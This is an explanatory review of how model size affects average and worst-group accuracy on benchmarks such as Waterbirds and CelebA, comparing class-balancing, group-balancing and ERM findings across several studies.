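# Model size, average accuracy and worst-group accuracy under class-balanced finetuning

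## What do average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and class-balanced finetuning mean?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers usually judge it by its average accuracy, the share of all examples that it classifies correctly. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is its accuracy on the group of examples it classifies least accurately, and can be far lower than the average. For example, a model that correctly classifies 97% of bird photographs overall may correctly classify only 60% of those that show a waterbird on land.

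Larger models tend to have higher average accuracy, but it is less clear whether they also have higher worst-group accuracy (WGA). Experimenters have found that WGA rises, stays the same or falls as models get larger, partly because they trained their models in different ways. One difference is whether they used class-balancing, which gives every class equal weight in training. Most of the direct evidence comes from image and text classifiers with about 3 million to 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which are much smaller than the language models of 2026.

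### Finetuning, features and groups

Building a classifier usually takes two stages. Pretraining trains a model on a large general collection of images or text, and finetuning trains it further on a smaller dataset for the task at hand. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) compared model sizes under class-balancing by finetuning pretrained models on four smaller datasets. The image models were pretrained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled photographs. The text models were versions of BERT, pretrained on books and English Wikipedia.

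The ordinary objective in finetuning is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the model f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Each x is an input, each y is its correct label, and the loss ℓ grows as the model's output gets further from the label. Every example has the same weight, 1/n, so a kind of example that makes up 1% of the training data gets 1% of the weight, however badly the model does on it.

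A model can learn any pattern that lowers this loss, even if the pattern is unrelated to what the label means. A core feature determines the label, such as the bird itself in a photograph of a bird. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data without determining it, such as the water behind a duck. Text has spurious features too. When crowd workers wrote sentences that contradict a given sentence, they often used words like "never" and "nobody", so a model can spot many contradictions from those words alone.

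*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) measures how much a model relies on such a feature by sorting examples into groups, one for each pair of a class and a value of the spurious feature. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four groups. Most training photographs of waterbirds have water behind them, so waterbirds on water are the majority group within their class and waterbirds on land are the minority group. A model that relies on the background will do well on the majority group and badly on the minority group.

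The groups depend on someone's prior judgement about which feature is spurious. If a model relies on another shortcut that nobody labelled, worst-group accuracy may not reveal it.

### Two accuracies from the same predictions

Suppose a dataset has k groups. Write a₁, …, aₖ for the model's accuracy on each group and p₁, …, pₖ for the groups' shares of the training data, which add up to 1. Then:

average accuracy = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₖaₖ

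worst-group accuracy = the smallest of a₁, a₂, …, aₖ

Some papers report worst-group error instead, which is 100% minus WGA.

The training shares of the bird dataset, Waterbirds, are 73.0% for landbirds on land, 3.8% for landbirds on water, 1.2% for waterbirds on land and 22.0% for waterbirds on water. Take a model with invented accuracies of 99%, 75%, 60% and 95% on those groups, in that order. Its average accuracy is

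0.730 × 99 + 0.038 × 75 + 0.012 × 60 + 0.220 × 95 = 96.7%

and its WGA is 60%. Now let the accuracy on waterbirds on land fall from 60% to 40%. WGA drops by 20 points, but the average loses only 0.012 × 20 = 0.24 points. If the accuracy on landbirds on land goes up by half a point at the same time, from 99% to 99.5%, the average gains 0.37 points from that group and ends slightly higher than it began, at 96.9%. Average accuracy can therefore rise while WGA falls, and a rising average is no evidence about the rare groups at all.

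A classifier that used only the background would be right on the two majority groups and wrong on the two minority groups. Its average accuracy would be 95%, but its WGA would be zero.

The weights in the first formula affect the average but not WGA. In most datasets the test examples have roughly the same mix of groups as the training examples, so the weighted average is the share of test examples that the model gets right. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds test set differently, with each kind of bird appearing equally often on land and on water, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. They then weighted the group accuracies by the training shares, and LaBonte and colleagues did the same. Without that correction, the invented model above would have an average of about 85% instead of 96.7%, and a plain mean of its four group accuracies would be 82%.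 Averages from papers that weight the groups differently are therefore not comparable.

WGA is also a guaranteed minimum for a model's accuracy on any mixture of the groups, because that accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies. Sagawa and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the loss. The guarantee covers changes in how common the groups are, but not changes within a group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), a moderate change in which species made up the minority group of Waterbirds lowered the WGA of most of the training methods compared.

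### The four datasets

Nearly all the experiments on model size and WGA use one or more of the same four datasets. The figures in the table come from LaBonte and colleagues. The class ratio is the number of training examples in the larger class divided by the number in the smaller class.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Class ratio | Smallest group | Training examples in that group | Test examples in that group |
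|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | Land or water background | 3.31:1 | Waterbirds on land | 56 (1.2%) | 642 |
| CelebA | Blond or non-blond hair in a celebrity photograph | Gender | 5.71:1 | Blond men | 1,387 (0.9%) | 180 |
| CivilComments (four-group version) | Toxic or non-toxic online comment | Whether the comment mentions a gender, LGBT, racial or religious identity | 7.85:1 | Toxic comments that mention no identity | 12,731 (4.7%) | 6,455 |
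| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or neither | Negation word in the second sentence | Balanced (three classes) | Second sentence follows and contains a negation | 1,521 (0.7%) | 886 |

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto landscapes from another, so that 95% of the training birds of each kind had the matching background. The dataset has only 4,795 training images, and some of its labels are wrong. Most researchers, including LaBonte and colleagues, leave these errors uncorrected to keep their results comparable with earlier ones.

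CivilComments exists in two versions. The four-group version merges eight identity categories into a single yes-or-no feature. The other keeps the categories apart and so has more groups, and a WGA from one version says little about the other. (The raw counts for CivilComments give a class ratio of 7.82:1; the published 7.85:1 comes from rounded shares.)

The spurious features also differ in how strongly they predict the label. In Waterbirds, the background nearly determines it. In MultiNLI, 76% of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the pairs without one. The correlation is much weaker in CivilComments, where 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. Model size is therefore unlikely to have the same effect on WGA in all four datasets.

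The group sizes in the last column of the table limit how precisely WGA can be measured. CelebA has only 180 blond men in its test set, so one photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Sagawa and colleagues estimate the sampling error (one standard deviation) at 3.7 points for a CelebA model with a WGA of 47.8%, and at 1.9 points for a Waterbirds model with a WGA of 63.7%. A difference of two or three points between two model sizes on CelebA is therefore weak evidence on its own.

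The gaps between the two accuracies are much larger than that. Sagawa and colleagues finetuned a ResNet-50, an image model with about 23.5 million parameters, and a BERT model with about 109 million, using ordinary ERM until the models fitted the training data almost perfectly. Average test accuracy was 97.3% and WGA 60.0% on Waterbirds, 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI. Accuracy on the *training* examples was at least 99.9% even for the worst group, so the models had fitted the rare examples, but what they learned from them did not carry over to new ones.

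### Class-balancing and group-balancing

Some of this failure may come from class imbalance rather than spurious features. A model that called every comment in CivilComments non-toxic would be right about 88.7% of the training data, and one that called every face in CelebA non-blond would be right about 85.1%. Both would have a WGA of zero because they would get every example in the smaller class wrong. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes partly to make it easier to see the effect of inequality between groups by itself.

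Class-balancing gives each class equal weight in training. It can work by discarding examples of the larger class (subsetting), drawing examples of the smaller class more often (upsampling), increasing the loss weight on the smaller class (upweighting), or discarding some examples of the larger class and upsampling the smaller one to correct the remaining imbalance (mixture balancing). These methods need only the class labels, which any dataset for training a classifier has.

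Group-balancing gives each *group* equal weight, so every training example needs an additional label, such as the background of a photograph or the identities a comment mentions. Collecting these labels costs money, and for attributes such as gender or religion it can raise privacy and fairness objections. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used a form of group-balancing to study model size in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, dividing the loss on each example by its group's share of the training data. Their results therefore come from a different intervention than those of LaBonte and colleagues, even on the same dataset.

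Class-balancing changes the total weight of each class but keeps the proportions within it, so groups can remain very unequal. The proportions stay exactly the same under upsampling and upweighting, and the same on average under subsetting, which discards examples at random. With two classes, each group's share of the training weight becomes half its share of its own class. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water each make up 5% of their class, so both end up with 2.5% of the training weight, the first rising from 1.2% and the second falling from 3.8%. The two majority groups hold 47.5% each. A classifier that used only the background would still be right 95% of the time, as before. Under group-balancing, each of the four groups would have 25%, and the background would carry no information about the bird.

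CelebA is similar. Class-balancing raises blond men from 0.9% of the training weight to 2.9%, but blond women then make up 47.1%, and the ratio between them stays at about 16 to 1. Class-balancing has almost no effect on the training weights in MultiNLI, because its three classes are already nearly equal, with 68,656, 68,897 and 68,622 training examples. Its groups still range from 67,376 examples down to 1,521, a ratio of 44 to 1.

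Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared class balancing with group balancing on all four datasets, using ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. The average WGA across the datasets was 73.5% for plain ERM, 76.2% with class upsampling and 69.6% with class subsetting. Group upsampling reached 78.4% and group subsetting 78.8%. Class upsampling therefore achieved about half the gain of group balancing, while class subsetting did worse than no balancing.

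These figures depend heavily on tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and dataset, and kept the combination and stopping point with the best WGA on a validation set (held-out data for choosing between models). That step needs group labels, even if the training does not. When they chose by average accuracy instead, WGA fell by 15.6 points for plain ERM and 13.1 points for class upsampling, several times the differences between the methods. Tuning also appears to explain much of why their ResNet-50 reached a WGA of 79.7% on CelebA with plain ERM, compared with 41.1% for the same architecture in the 2019 experiment. A trend with model size means little unless the experimenters treat every size alike, and LaBonte and colleagues did not stop any of their runs early.

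Training length matters because a model may come to fit every training example. The interpolation threshold is the model size at which training accuracy reaches 100% under a given training procedure, and a model larger than that is overparameterised. Memorisation means fitting a training example through details peculiar to it, which do not help on new examples. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) measures it as the probability that a model trained on the whole dataset gets an example's label right, minus the probability that a model trained without that example does. The models in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) behaved as would be expected if they had memorised minority examples. They often classified every minority example in the training set correctly, but in several cases their WGA on unseen data was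 below 10%.

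## What did the first studies of model size and worst-group accuracy find?

Two early studies reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that larger image models had higher average accuracy than small ones but were much less accurate on the rarest groups. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that larger models were no less accurate on those groups and sometimes more accurate. Most of the difference arises because Sagawa and colleagues gave extra weight to rare groups during training, while Pham and colleagues gave every example the same weight.

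### Upweighting rare groups helped only small models

The 2020 experiments followed up on a 2019 finding by some of the same researchers. Giving rare groups more weight had improved WGA only when they also used strong regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values that can stop a model from fitting every training example. Without the penalty, the networks reached zero training error. Sagawa and colleagues suspected that adding parameters might have the same effect as weakening the penalty, since both make it easier for a model to fit every training example.

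They tested this with their group-balanced loss, which divides the loss on each example by its group's share of the training data. This gives examples from rare groups much more weight. CelebA has 71,629 training photographs of non-blond women and 1,387 of blond men, so one photograph of a blond man counts as much as about 52 of non-blond women. In Waterbirds, one image of a waterbird on land counts as much as about 62 of landbirds on land.

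They varied model size differently on the two datasets. For CelebA, they trained a ResNet10, a small image network, from scratch on the photographs. They changed its width, which sets how many features each layer computes, from 1 to 96. They trained each model for 50 passes through the data.

The Waterbirds models used a fixed ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, x. From x, each model computed m new features of the form max(0, w·x), each with its own fixed random direction w. The only trained part was a logistic regression, which gives each new feature a weight and adds up the results. "Model size" here means m, which ranged from 1 to 10,000, so even the largest model had only about 10,000 trained parameters.

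Average accuracy rose with model size on both datasets, but worst-group accuracy fell. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 74.4% for the smallest model, with width 1, and below 40% for models wide enough to fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, it was highest, at 73.4%, with 90 random features, and was at most 57.6% for models that fitted all the training data. Sampling error on these groups is only a few percentage points, too small to explain these drops.

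The small models had not fitted their training data. Their worst-group *training* error was 12.4% on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds, and the gap between their worst-group training and test error was much smaller than in the large models. The large models correctly classified every training photograph of blond men and of waterbirds on land, but made the most mistakes on these groups at test time.

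Sagawa and colleagues also trained the same kinds of model with plain ERM, without upweighting. Average error again fell with size, to 4.6% on CelebA at width 96 and 4.2% on Waterbirds at 6,000 features. Worst-group error was high at every size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. Increasing model size did little harm under ERM because even the small models did badly. Upweighting gave small models a large advantage over ERM, but large models lost that advantage. On Waterbirds, the best large upweighted model was less than two points better than the typical ERM model.

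A plausible reason is that the weights stop mattering once a model fits all its training data. If the loss on a photograph is already close to zero, multiplying it by 52 leaves it close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Rosset and colleagues for a simple case. If a logistic regression can fit all its training data, then as the regularisation penalty shrinks towards zero, it approaches the same classifier however the examples are weighted.

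The original experiments widened a ResNet10 on CelebA and added random features on Waterbirds, and worst-group error clearly rose with model size under group upweighting. Later descriptions sometimes leave out the upweighting. LaBonte and colleagues, for example, say the experiment showed that wider ResNet-18 models have lower worst-group accuracy when trained with empirical risk minimization on imbalanced classes.

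The small upweighted models also performed poorly overall. The CelebA model with a worst-group error of 25.6% had an average error of 11.3%, more than twice the 4.6% of the largest ERM model. Choosing it over the ERM model would improve accuracy on blond men but lower average accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues then tested how much the harm depended on fitting the training data completely. They raised the regularisation penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CelebA and from essentially zero to 0.1 on Waterbirds, and the large models no longer reached zero training error. Large models trained with upweighting then had much lower worst-group error than before, but higher average error. ERM models still did poorly on the worst group.

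With regularisation, a smaller model still had the best worst-group error on CelebA, but larger models now seemed to do better on Waterbirds within the range tested. On CelebA, the researchers also lowered the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 to keep training stable, so the penalty was not the only change. Even so, the results make it hard to attribute larger models' worse worst-group error to the number of parameters alone.

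### Discarding data reversed the trend

Sagawa and colleagues next balanced the groups by keeping every example of the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others. This left 5,548 of the 162,770 photographs in CelebA (3.4%) and 224 of the 4,795 in Waterbirds. They trained on the remaining data with plain ERM, since the groups were now the same size.

Larger models now had lower average error and lower worst-group error on both datasets. A large CelebA model reached 11.1% average error and 15.1% worst-group error. The best upweighted model, a small one trained on all the data, had almost the same average error, 11.3%, but a worst-group error of 25.6%. Discarding more than 96% of the photographs therefore lowered worst-group error by about 10 points compared with upweighting. Average accuracy was still 6.5 points lower than that of the best ERM model trained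 on the full data.

This reversal seems to be the most informative result in the study. Upweighting and subsampling both give each group a quarter of the total weight, and Sagawa and colleagues used the same kinds of model for both, but worst-group error rose with model size under upweighting and fell under subsampling. The effect of model size evidently depends on more than the group weights.

Subsampling changes how useful the spurious feature is for fitting individual examples. In the full Waterbirds training set, the background points to the wrong kind of bird in only 240 of 4,795 photographs, and reweighting doesn't change that number. A large model could rely on the background and memorise the 240 exceptions. In the subsample, the background is wrong for 112 of the 224 photographs, so relying on it doesn't reduce the number of photographs the model has to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues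 gave this explanation and supported it with simulations.

The researchers also made 500 passes through the subsamples, instead of the 50 they made through the full data, because each subsampled pass was so short. With batches of 128 photographs, that is roughly 22,000 updates on CelebA, compared with 64,000 on the full data. A large model in the subsampled runs was trained on each photograph of a blond man ten times as often as a large upweighted model, yet it classified new ones far better. Repeated exposure to rare photographs is therefore unlikely to be the only reason large upweighted models failed, although the comparison does not isolate its effect.

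The result does not carry over automatically to class-balancing, which leaves the link between background and bird intact.

### Ordinary training with larger pretrained models

Pham and colleagues studied training without group labels, so they used plain ERM throughout. They also used architectures closer to those in everyday use. For images, they varied the depth of ResNets and VGG networks, and the width of ResNet-18 and MobileNet, a family of models designed for phones and similar devices. For text, they varied the depth and width of BERT.

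They tested these models on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and the usual CelebA hair-colour task. They added a second CelebA task, predicting whether a person is wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Its smallest group, people with earrings but no lipstick, has 4,516 training photographs, more than three times as many as the blond men in the hair-colour task.

Within each series of model sizes, they kept the training settings the same and trained to convergence, with average training accuracy at or near 100%. They averaged the errors over the last ten passes through the data. They also reshuffled the training, validation and test examples, keeping the group proportions fixed. They then trained again to see whether the trends held, which is a useful check on datasets where the rarest group is so small.

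Among pretrained models, worst-group error fell steadily with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but stayed about the same on both CelebA tasks. Making models deeper gave the same pattern as making them wider. Models trained from scratch did worse than pretrained ones overall, and their worst-group error changed little with size on any dataset.

The size of the Waterbirds gain is uncertain. Pham and colleagues write that a pretrained ResNet-152 lowered worst-group error by "approximately 18.39%" compared with a ResNet-18, but they do not say whether they mean percentage points or a share of the ResNet-18's error. (LaBonte and colleagues count 58.1 million parameters in the ResNet-152 and 11.2 million in the ResNet-18.) Elsewhere, Pham and colleagues report an ERM worst-group accuracy of 39.47% on Waterbirds, or an error of about 60.5%, without naming the model. If the ResNet-18 had that error,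 the ResNet-152's error would be about 42% on the first reading and 49% on the second. Both would be substantial improvements, but the text does not settle which reading is right, so it would be a mistake to quote the figure as an 18-point gain.

Even the larger figure is small next to what group labels can achieve. Pham and colleagues compared their ERM results with the 2019 results for group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a method that uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group:

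| Dataset | WGA with ERM | WGA with group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 39.47% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 58.41% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 77.7% |

The two columns come from different experiments, so the exact gaps between them mean little. But the 45-point gap on Waterbirds is far larger than the gain Pham and colleagues got there from a larger ResNet. They recommend group DRO when group labels are available and larger pretrained models otherwise. Recommending larger models seems reasonable for Waterbirds and MultiNLI. For CelebA, their results suggest only that a larger model would do no harm.

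*AGRO* (2022), a paper about finding groups on which a model makes many errors, compared several pretrained models on MultiNLI under ERM. Larger models and better pretraining raised both average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, but the gap between the two did not change. The gain in worst-group accuracy may therefore reflect a general improvement in accuracy rather than less reliance on negation words.

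The other source, *the effects of scale on worst-group performance* (2022), is a set of informal research notes on pretrained ResNets under ERM, with results averaged over 11 random seeds. As model size increased, the gap between groups did not shrink consistently on CelebA, and it shrank slightly on Waterbirds. The notes are weak support because they are unreviewed and give few details. They do raise a fair concern about using the same training settings at every size, since the best settings for a small model may not be the best for a large one. Pham and colleagues' results are open to the same concern. Shared settings could hide a gain on CelebA or exaggerate one elsewhere.

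### Which differences explain the disagreement?

The two studies differ in several respects at once:

| | Sagawa and colleagues, CelebA | Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds | Pham and colleagues, main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Loss weighted to give groups equal influence | Loss weighted to give groups equal influence | Plain ERM |
| Pretraining | None | ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet | Pretrained and from-scratch models compared |
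| Layers trained | All | Only a logistic regression on fixed features | All |
| How size varies | Width of a ResNet10, from 1 to 96 | Number of random features, from 1 to 10,000 | Depth or width of standard architectures |
| Fit to the training data | Incomplete for small models, complete for large ones | Incomplete for small models, complete for large ones | Average training accuracy at or near 100% |
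| Worst-group error as size increases | Rises | Rises | Falls for pretrained models on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, otherwise flat |

The training objective is the best-supported explanation for why the two studies' headline conclusions differ. Sagawa and colleagues based theirs on upweighted training, while Pham and colleagues used ordinary training (ERM). When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the weighted loss with ERM, the large rise in worst-group error disappeared. Pham and colleagues repeated the 2020 set-ups, with the ResNet10 and the random features, under ERM. Worst-group error fell slightly on CelebA and then levelled off. On Waterbirds it fell at first and stayed around 50% beyond 1,000 features. Both teams therefore found that adding parameters under ERM did not raise worst-group error much.

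The objective does not explain why some of Pham and colleagues' models improved. Pretraining is the more likely cause, since only the pretrained models got better with size. Sagawa and colleagues had also used a pretrained network for Waterbirds, but their larger models only added more random combinations of the same ResNet-18 output. This gave the models more capacity to fit the training set without changing the pretrained features they started from. A larger network in Pham and colleagues' experiment, such as a ResNet-152, had been pretrained at that size, so it may also have started with better features for recognising birds.

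Pretraining is not enough to make worst-group accuracy improve with model size, because larger pretrained models did no better than smaller ones on CelebA. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that ImageNet has many bird categories but none for hair colour, so better ImageNet features help more with classifying birds than with classifying hair colour.

The choice of layers to train looks less important for the 2020 result, because worst-group error rose both when Sagawa and colleagues trained the whole network on CelebA and when they trained only the final classifier on Waterbirds. The choice between depth and width does not seem to matter much either, since Pham and colleagues found similar trends with both.

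The range of model sizes may matter more. Much of the drop in worst-group accuracy in the 2020 experiments occurred as models grew from too small to fit the training data to large enough to fit all of it. Pham and colleagues mostly compared models that already fitted nearly all of their training data, so they might have missed a similar drop even if they had upweighted the rare groups. Neither team finetuned a series of whole pretrained networks with upweighted groups, which would have shown whether better pretrained features can offset the drop. Neither team balanced the classes alone either, as LaBonte and colleagues did when they repeated the ResNet experiments in 2024.

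## How do the two accuracies change with size when finetuning is class-balanced?

LaBonte and colleagues (2024) found that larger pretrained models usually had higher worst-group accuracy (WGA), as long as the classes had equal weight and the balancing method suited the dataset. With unbalanced classes or an unsuitable method, WGA stayed level or fell as models got larger. Average accuracy rose with size in every case. But they plotted average accuracy on training examples and WGA on test examples, so the study is much better evidence about WGA than about how the two accuracies compare.

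### Eleven models trained in the same way

The main experiments finetuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a family of convolutional image networks, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and five sizes of BERT on CivilComments and MultiNLI. Each size started from its own pretrained weights.

| Model | Parameters | Layers or blocks | Width (first stage for ConvNeXt-V2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 Atto | 3.4 million | 12 | 40 |
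| ConvNeXt-V2 Femto | 4.8 million | 12 | 48 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Pico | 8.6 million | 12 | 64 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Nano | 15.0 million | 14 | 80 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Tiny | 27.9 million | 18 | 96 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Base | 87.7 million | 36 | 128 |
| BERT Tiny | 4.4 million | 2 | 128 |
| BERT Mini | 11.2 million | 4 | 256 |
| BERT Small | 28.8 million | 4 | 512 |
| BERT Medium | 41.4 million | 8 | 512 |
| BERT Base | 109 million | 12 | 768 |

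The largest model in each family has about 25 times as many parameters as the smallest. (In their main text, LaBonte and colleagues put the top of the range at 101 million, but they list BERT Base at 109 million. Their list also has the headings for BERT's width and depth the wrong way round.)

They trained every model size with the same settings. They used AdamW, a common optimiser, with a starting learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 32 examples, and made 100 passes through Waterbirds and 20 through each of the other datasets. On CelebA, this was about three times the usual number of updates. They did not tune these settings, and chose only the class ratio for mixture balancing by validation.

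By the end of training, the Base models had losses of roughly 0.0001 on Waterbirds, 0.001 on CelebA and CivilComments, and 0.01 on MultiNLI. Even a loss of 0.01 corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 99%. Because no run was stopped early, each result comes from a model that trained for a long time and may be well past its best point. This matters most for upsampling and upweighting, since WGA can collapse late in training under both.

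### WGA rose under some balancing methods and fell under others

The best balancing method differed between datasets. The table gives the method with the highest validation WGA at the Base size, its average test WGA over three runs, and the trend that LaBonte and colleagues report for suitably balanced models.

| Dataset | Best method at Base size | Test WGA at Base size | Trend as size increased |
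|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Mixture balancing, 2:1 | 81.1% | Rose, and kept rising well past the interpolation threshold |
| CelebA | Subsetting | 74.1% | Rose, and kept rising well past the interpolation threshold |
| CivilComments | Mixture balancing, 3:1 | 77.6% | Rose, then fell slightly past the interpolation threshold |

The ratios describe how much of the larger class remains after discarding. Waterbirds has 3,682 training photographs of landbirds and 1,113 of waterbirds. A 2:1 mixture keeps 2,226 of the landbirds and all the waterbirds, and draws each waterbird twice as often as each landbird.

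Without class-balancing, or with the wrong balancing method, WGA stayed level or fell with model size. It fell most steeply under upsampling and upweighting on CivilComments, where the WGA of large models collapsed. Mixture balancing gives toxic and non-toxic comments the same equal total weight as those two methods, but its WGA on this dataset mostly rose with size, so equal class weights are not enough to make larger models better on the worst group.

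LaBonte and colleagues also chose between balancing methods by worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any whole class, which needs no group labels. On all three datasets, they chose the same method as with validation WGA. A practitioner could therefore have found the appropriate method without knowing the groups, at least for the Base models used in this comparison. This partly addresses a concern about the finding that scaling helps with "appropriate" balancing, which would be close to circular if the only way to recognise an appropriate method were to see which one gave the best WGA.

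The differences between methods were sometimes small. Upsampling reached 79.9% on Waterbirds, 1.2 points below mixture balancing, so the ranking of those two methods on that dataset is uncertain.

### How large were the gains?

LaBonte and colleagues report that scaling raises WGA by "up to 12%" for models that fit all their training data and by "up to 40%" for models that do not. They do not say whether these are percentage points or relative changes. Zhang (2025), who co-wrote the 2024 study, reports in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* that WGA on Waterbirds with mixture balancing rose from 69.2% for ConvNeXt-V2 Atto to 81.1% for Base. The 12% figure is therefore almost certainly in percentage points, since this gain is 11.9 points but 17% in relative terms.

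The 40-point gain, the largest in the study, probably comes from MultiNLI, where BERT did not reach 100% training accuracy at any size. If so, it came from ordinary finetuning and doesn't measure the benefit of class-balancing, because MultiNLI was already balanced.

A 40-point gain also implies that the smallest models did very badly. BERT Base had a WGA of 65.7% on MultiNLI in the 2019 experiment by Sagawa and colleagues. If it scored about the same here, a model 40 points lower would score roughly 26%, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three classes. A model can do worse than guessing on a group if it follows a misleading cue, such as treating a negation word as a sign of contradiction. Some of the gain may therefore come from larger models relying less on negation. But a model that small may also understand the sentences poorly in general, which would fit the unchanged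 gap between the two accuracies in *AGRO*.

Zhang gives two more figures, which are harder to use. One is a gain of up to 12% on CivilComments between BERT Small and BERT Base. This fits poorly with the slight decline past the interpolation threshold in the 2024 paper, unless most of the gain came before the threshold. The other is a loss of more than 10% from scaling on unbalanced data, but Zhang does not name the dataset. The thesis reuses the figures from the 2024 paper, so it adds detail to the original results but does not replicate them.

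Even with suitable class-balancing, the largest models did worse than some smaller models from other studies. On CelebA, ConvNeXt-V2 Base was 14 points below the 2019 result for group DRO. LaBonte and colleagues acknowledge that class-balancing improves WGA less than more targeted methods, and value it mainly because it helps isolate the effect of unequal groups.

Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to tune a ResNet-50 trained with plain ERM. On CelebA, it scored more than five points higher than the class-balanced ConvNeXt-V2 Base, which is nearly four times as large. Tuning can evidently matter as much as a large increase in parameters, so the trends with size hold for one training recipe and might differ under another.

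### Repeating the ResNet experiments with balanced classes

LaBonte and colleagues suspected that Pham and colleagues had reached "overly pessimistic" conclusions about model size because they had not balanced the classes. LaBonte and colleagues repeated the ResNet experiments with their own training settings, once without balancing and once with the best balancing method for each dataset. The five ResNets had between 11.2 million and 58.1 million parameters.

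On Waterbirds, balancing made worst-group accuracy (WGA) rise much more with size, both when training the whole network and when training only the last layer, which turns the network's final features into a class. On CelebA, balancing raised WGA a great deal at every size but did not change the trend with size, so a larger ResNet gained no more from its extra parameters than it had without balancing.

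The charge of pessimism is therefore only partly fair. Balancing increased the gain that Pham and colleagues had found on Waterbirds but did not overturn their flat result on CelebA. Their Waterbirds gain under plain ERM is also hard to reconcile with the claim by LaBonte and colleagues that scaling helps WGA "only" in conjunction with appropriate class-balancing. It would be more accurate to say that suitable balancing makes a gain from scaling larger and more likely.

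The Waterbirds runs that trained only the last layer may help explain why size helps. In these runs, the number of trained parameters depends only on how many features the last layer receives, which is 512 in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 and 2,048 in the three larger ResNets. With two classes, that makes about 1,000 trained parameters for the two smaller networks and 4,100 for the others. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 therefore have the same number of trained parameters, although their total sizes range from 23.5 million to 58.1 million. Any difference among those three must come from the pretrained features, because the extra parameters stay fixed during finetuning and cannot memorise anything about the birds. LaBonte and colleagues describe the trend over all five sizes without separating these three, so this evidence is only suggestive.

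On CelebA, WGA rose with size for class-balanced ConvNeXt-V2 models but not for class-balanced ResNets. Differences in architecture, pretraining or the range of sizes could be responsible. The largest ResNet has about 5 times as many parameters as the smallest, compared with 26 times for ConvNeXt-V2. That is 2.4 doublings for the ResNets and 4.7 for ConvNeXt-V2, so if WGA rose equally with each doubling, the total gain would be about half as large across the ResNets. There are so few test photographs of blond men that a gain of a few points could easily be missed.

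LaBonte and colleagues also finetuned Swin Transformer, an image network with a different internal design, at 29, 50 and 88 million parameters. They report that it scaled like ConvNeXt-V2 and that the balancing methods kept the same order. This makes it less likely that the main result is specific to one architecture. But three sizes spanning a factor of three are limited evidence of a trend, and the flat ResNet result on CelebA shows that the behaviour is not the same in every family.

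### The averages came from training data

LaBonte and colleagues write that average accuracy "consistently increases with model size regardless of class-balancing", and conclude that average accuracy and worst-group accuracy scale in "starkly different" ways. This is the study's most direct statement about the two accuracies together, but the evidence for it is weaker than the wording suggests.

The captions to the average accuracy plots label the quantity *train* average accuracy, and the main text calls these figures "training accuracy plots". The worst-group accuracy plots show accuracy on test examples. A comparison between the two sets of plots therefore involves a change from training to test examples as well as from all groups to the worst group.

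| | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Plotted for each size | No plot, but it must be 100% wherever average training accuracy is 100% |
| Test examples | No plot | Plotted for each size |

Average training accuracy is almost certain to rise with model size, because larger models fit the training set more easily. A model with perfect training accuracy and poor worst-group accuracy on the test set may also have failed to generalise to common groups, which can't be determined from its average training accuracy.

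One would need the average test accuracy for every model size and balancing method, along with the WGA from the same runs, to tell whether the two accuracies diverge with size. LaBonte and colleagues do not report those averages in their text or tables.

The claim could still be true of test data. About 11% of the comments in CivilComments are toxic. Suppose a larger model were 10 points less accurate on both groups of toxic comments and 1.3 points more accurate on both groups of non-toxic ones. Its average accuracy would hardly change, because the loss on the small class and the gain on the large one would nearly cancel. With a slightly bigger gain on non-toxic comments, the average would rise while WGA fell by 10 points. Classifying somewhat more comments as non-toxic would be enough to cause this.

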